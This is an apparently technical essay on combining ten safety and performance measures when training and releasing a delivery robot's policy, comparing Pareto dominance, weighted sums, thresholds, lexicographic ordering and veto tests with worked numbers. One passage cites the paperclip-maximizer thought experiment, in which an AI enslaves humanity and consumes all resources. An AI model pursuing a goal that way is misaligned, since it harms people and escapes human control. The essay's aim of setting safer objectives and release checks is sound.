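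The weights are hard to find. Suppose crossing safety has strict priority over speed and clearance. Policy D scores 9 at crossings and a combined 6 on the other two objectives, while C scores 8 and 11. If speed and clearance each have a weight of 1, crossing safety needs a weight above 5 for D to rank first. If another policy scored 8.9 at crossings and 11 on the rest, the weight would have to exceed 50. The required weight depends on how close other policies come to D's crossing score, which an operator can't know in advance.

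Silver and colleagues suggest that almost any reward could produce general abilities in a rich enough environment, even a reward for collecting round pebbles. They weren't trying to determine which rewards lead to acceptable behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

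### When dominance rejects almost nothing

Keeping the scores separate doesn't determine which policy to use. Suppose policy U scores 0.991 on one measure and 0 on the other nine, while V scores 0.99 on all ten. V doesn't dominate U, although hardly anyone would choose U. The equal-weight sum, which ranked G and H badly, ranks these two correctly, giving V 9.9 and U 0.991.

U's advantage of 0.001 would also be very hard to confirm. If each score is the share of 1,000 test deliveries completed without an incident, U has about nine incidents on the measure where it does better, and V has about ten. In nearly half of such tests, V would do at least as well as U on that measure by luck, and would then appear to dominate U. The operator would need about 75,000 deliveries with each policy to make the difference twice its standard error.

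Dominance can still be useful with four objectives. Reed describes a search for the best set of wells for monitoring polluted groundwater, with each set judged on cost, two kinds of error and uncertainty. Of 33 million possible sets, 2,570 were Pareto optimal, and people narrowed these down to three compromises. But if 33 million options had random scores on ten independent objectives, about 640,000 would be Pareto optimal.

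Someone therefore has to decide how much loss on one measure to accept for a given gain on another. Here is how several rules treat the two pairs of policies.

| Rule | U or V | G or H | Losses that gains elsewhere can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | Undecided | Undecided | None |
| Equal-weight sum | V | G | Any loss, if the gains add up to more |
| At least 0.8 on every measure | V | H | Only losses that leave the score at 0.8 or higher |
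| Strict priority ordering | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Any loss on a lower-priority measure |
| Highest worst score | V | H | Any loss that leaves the worst score higher than before |
| At least 0.8 on the average of each of three groups | V | H | Losses within a group, if its average stays at 0.8 or higher |

### Hard thresholds

A threshold sharply separates nearly equal scores. With a minimum of 0.8 on each measure, a policy that scores 0.79 on one and 1.0 on the rest fails, while one that scores 0.8 on everything passes. As with aspiration levels, choosing ten minimums is also hard without knowing what is attainable.

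Ghasemi and Crowley suggest a conceptual framework in which a hard filter enforces non-negotiable safety constraints, and more flexible ethical choices are made only among the actions that pass it. They warn that rules written in advance can be brittle in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations, which is also true of their own filter. For example, a minimum score for road crossings doesn't specify what the robot should do when a police officer waves it into the road.

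### Strict priority orderings

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train policies to follow a strict order of priority. Starting with the set Π₀ of all policies, they define

Π_i = the policies π in Π_(i−1) for which J_i(π) is within ε_i of the highest J_i in Π_(i−1).

They keep the policies that are best on the first objective, up to a tolerance, then the best of those on the second, and so on. Unlike a threshold, this doesn't require knowing how much safety is attainable, but it does require putting the objectives in the right order. With zero tolerance, G beats H unless crossing safety comes first, because G is better on every other measure. U even beats V if the one measure U does well on comes first.

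Without a tolerance, lower priorities only break ties, as in Fourman's method. Adding a tolerance means that an option that isn't chosen can change which of the others wins. Suppose crossing safety comes first, with a tolerance of 1, and clearance second. Policy C scores 8 at crossings and 6 on clearance, while D scores 9 and 2. Both pass the first stage, and C wins on clearance. If a third policy scores 9.5 at crossings and 1 on clearance, C is more than one point behind the best crossing score and drops out, so D wins.

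Skalse and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their algorithms converge to the policy that the ordering selects. For the algorithms that estimate the value of each action, one condition is that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state. That difference generally can't be known beforehand. For any tolerance τ, they prove a weaker guarantee that the eventual loss is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision allows a total loss of up to 1. This guarantee covers only the first two objectives, so it doesn't apply to the other eight when there are ten measures.

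Their other family of algorithms sums the gradients for all the objectives, using weights it adjusts during training. Each objective's learning rate must eventually become negligible compared with the one before it, so learning for a tenth priority would probably be extremely slow. Skalse and colleagues also point out that their methods aim for a safe final policy and don't guarantee safety during training.

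### Worst scores and composites

Ranking policies by their worst score gets both pairs right, but it ignores all the other scores. A policy that scores 0.5 on all ten measures beats one that scores 0.49 on one and 1.0 on the other nine. The rule also works only if equal scores on different measures are equally bad. The aircraft study avoids this problem because it takes the worst noise level among three aircraft and never compares noise with price.

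Noise in the estimates distorts this rule more as measures are added. If a policy's true scores are all equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed, its lowest estimate is on average 0.6 standard errors too low with two measures and 1.5 with ten. This bias almost disappears when one score is clearly the lowest, so the rule favours such a policy over an evenly balanced one with the same true minimum.

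Grouping ten measures into three composites makes comparisons easier. If the composites are independent, dominance ranks a quarter of random pairs. Park and Sung's theorem shows that averaging with positive weights can keep the resulting policies Pareto optimal, but G may be Pareto optimal too, so Pareto optimality offers little protection.

The larger the group, the more its average hides a single low score. In a group of three that includes crossing safety, G averages 0.67 and H averages 0.87. In a group of five the averages are 0.80 and 0.86, and in a group of seven they are equal. Using the worst score in each group instead of the average would keep G's zero visible. It would also help when two measures agree in ordinary tests but differ in rare events.

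### Separate scores with one training signal

The operator can also keep ten scores on record and train on a combination of them. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how to limit the effect of one part of a combined reward. The paper is about search agents, which are AI systems that look up information to answer questions, rather than about safety. Its reward is the answer's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the answer matches the correct one, plus a quarter of a retrieval score with the same range. Better retrieval can therefore offset a loss of at most 0.25 in the answer score, and a perfect answer always outranks one that scores zero.

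The researchers checked the weight before training on the combined reward. They took 768 groups of five saved attempts, tried several weights for the retrieval score, and measured how often the bonus at each weight reversed the order of two attempts with different answer scores. An operator could do the same with saved policies and decide whether each reversal is acceptable. Such a test would show that equal weights put G ahead of H, which should be enough to reject equal weights.

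With several bonuses, the limit has to apply to their total, because nine bonuses of up to 0.25 each could add 2.25 and outweigh any difference on a main score that runs from 0 to 1. The main weakness of this approach is that the saved policies predate training on the new reward. Training then favours trade-offs that lose little reward under the chosen weights, and these may be rare in the saved data. Separate scores will reveal this problem but can't prevent it.

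### What to measure, what to optimize and what can veto a release

Much of the disagreement about keeping safety objectives separate comes from treating three of the operator's decisions as one: what to measure, what to optimize during training, and which results can block a release. The ten measures don't need the same role in all three decisions.

The case for keeping safety objectives separate is strongest in measurement. If nobody relies on dominance to rank the policies, recording an eleventh score makes the choice no harder. The extra score takes testing time and some of the reviewers' attention, but separate scores let reviewers see where a policy does worse in exchange for gains elsewhere, and apply new weights to old results.

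With ten measures, optimizing a weighted sum or a few composite scores may be the only practical choice. The weights will probably be somewhat wrong, but this does less damage if the operator treats them as provisional and checks all ten scores after each training run.

A veto suits harms that no gain elsewhere should offset. The people responsible for the consequences should set these limits before they see the results, because they may be tempted to lower a limit that an otherwise excellent policy just misses. Each veto also adds a chance of rejecting a good policy by mistake. Suppose a policy must complete at least 98.5% of deliveries without an incident on each of ten measures, and its true rate on each is 99%. In a test of 1,000 deliveries, it passes any one measure about 95% of the time. If the measures are independent, it passes all ten only about 61% of the time.

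Lowering the limit to 98.1% would raise that figure to about 97%. But a policy with a true rate of 98% on one measure would then pass that measure 47% of the time, up from 15%. With 5,000 deliveries and the original limit, the good policy would pass all ten measures more than 99% of the time, and the bad one would pass its weak measure less than 1% of the time. A reliable veto therefore depends more on the amount of testing than on the exact limit.

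Repeated attempts also weaken a veto. If the operator submits ten policies that each have a true rate of 98% on the same measure, the chance that at least one passes that measure's 1,000-delivery test is about 80%. Testing the winner again on new deliveries reduces this risk, as long as the operator doesn't keep submitting policies until one passes both tests.

A veto on crossing safety would stop G, but the next training run may well produce a similar policy if the training signal still weights every measure equally. To prevent this, the operator would also have to raise the weight on crossing safety above 1.5 or change how the training signal combines the scores.
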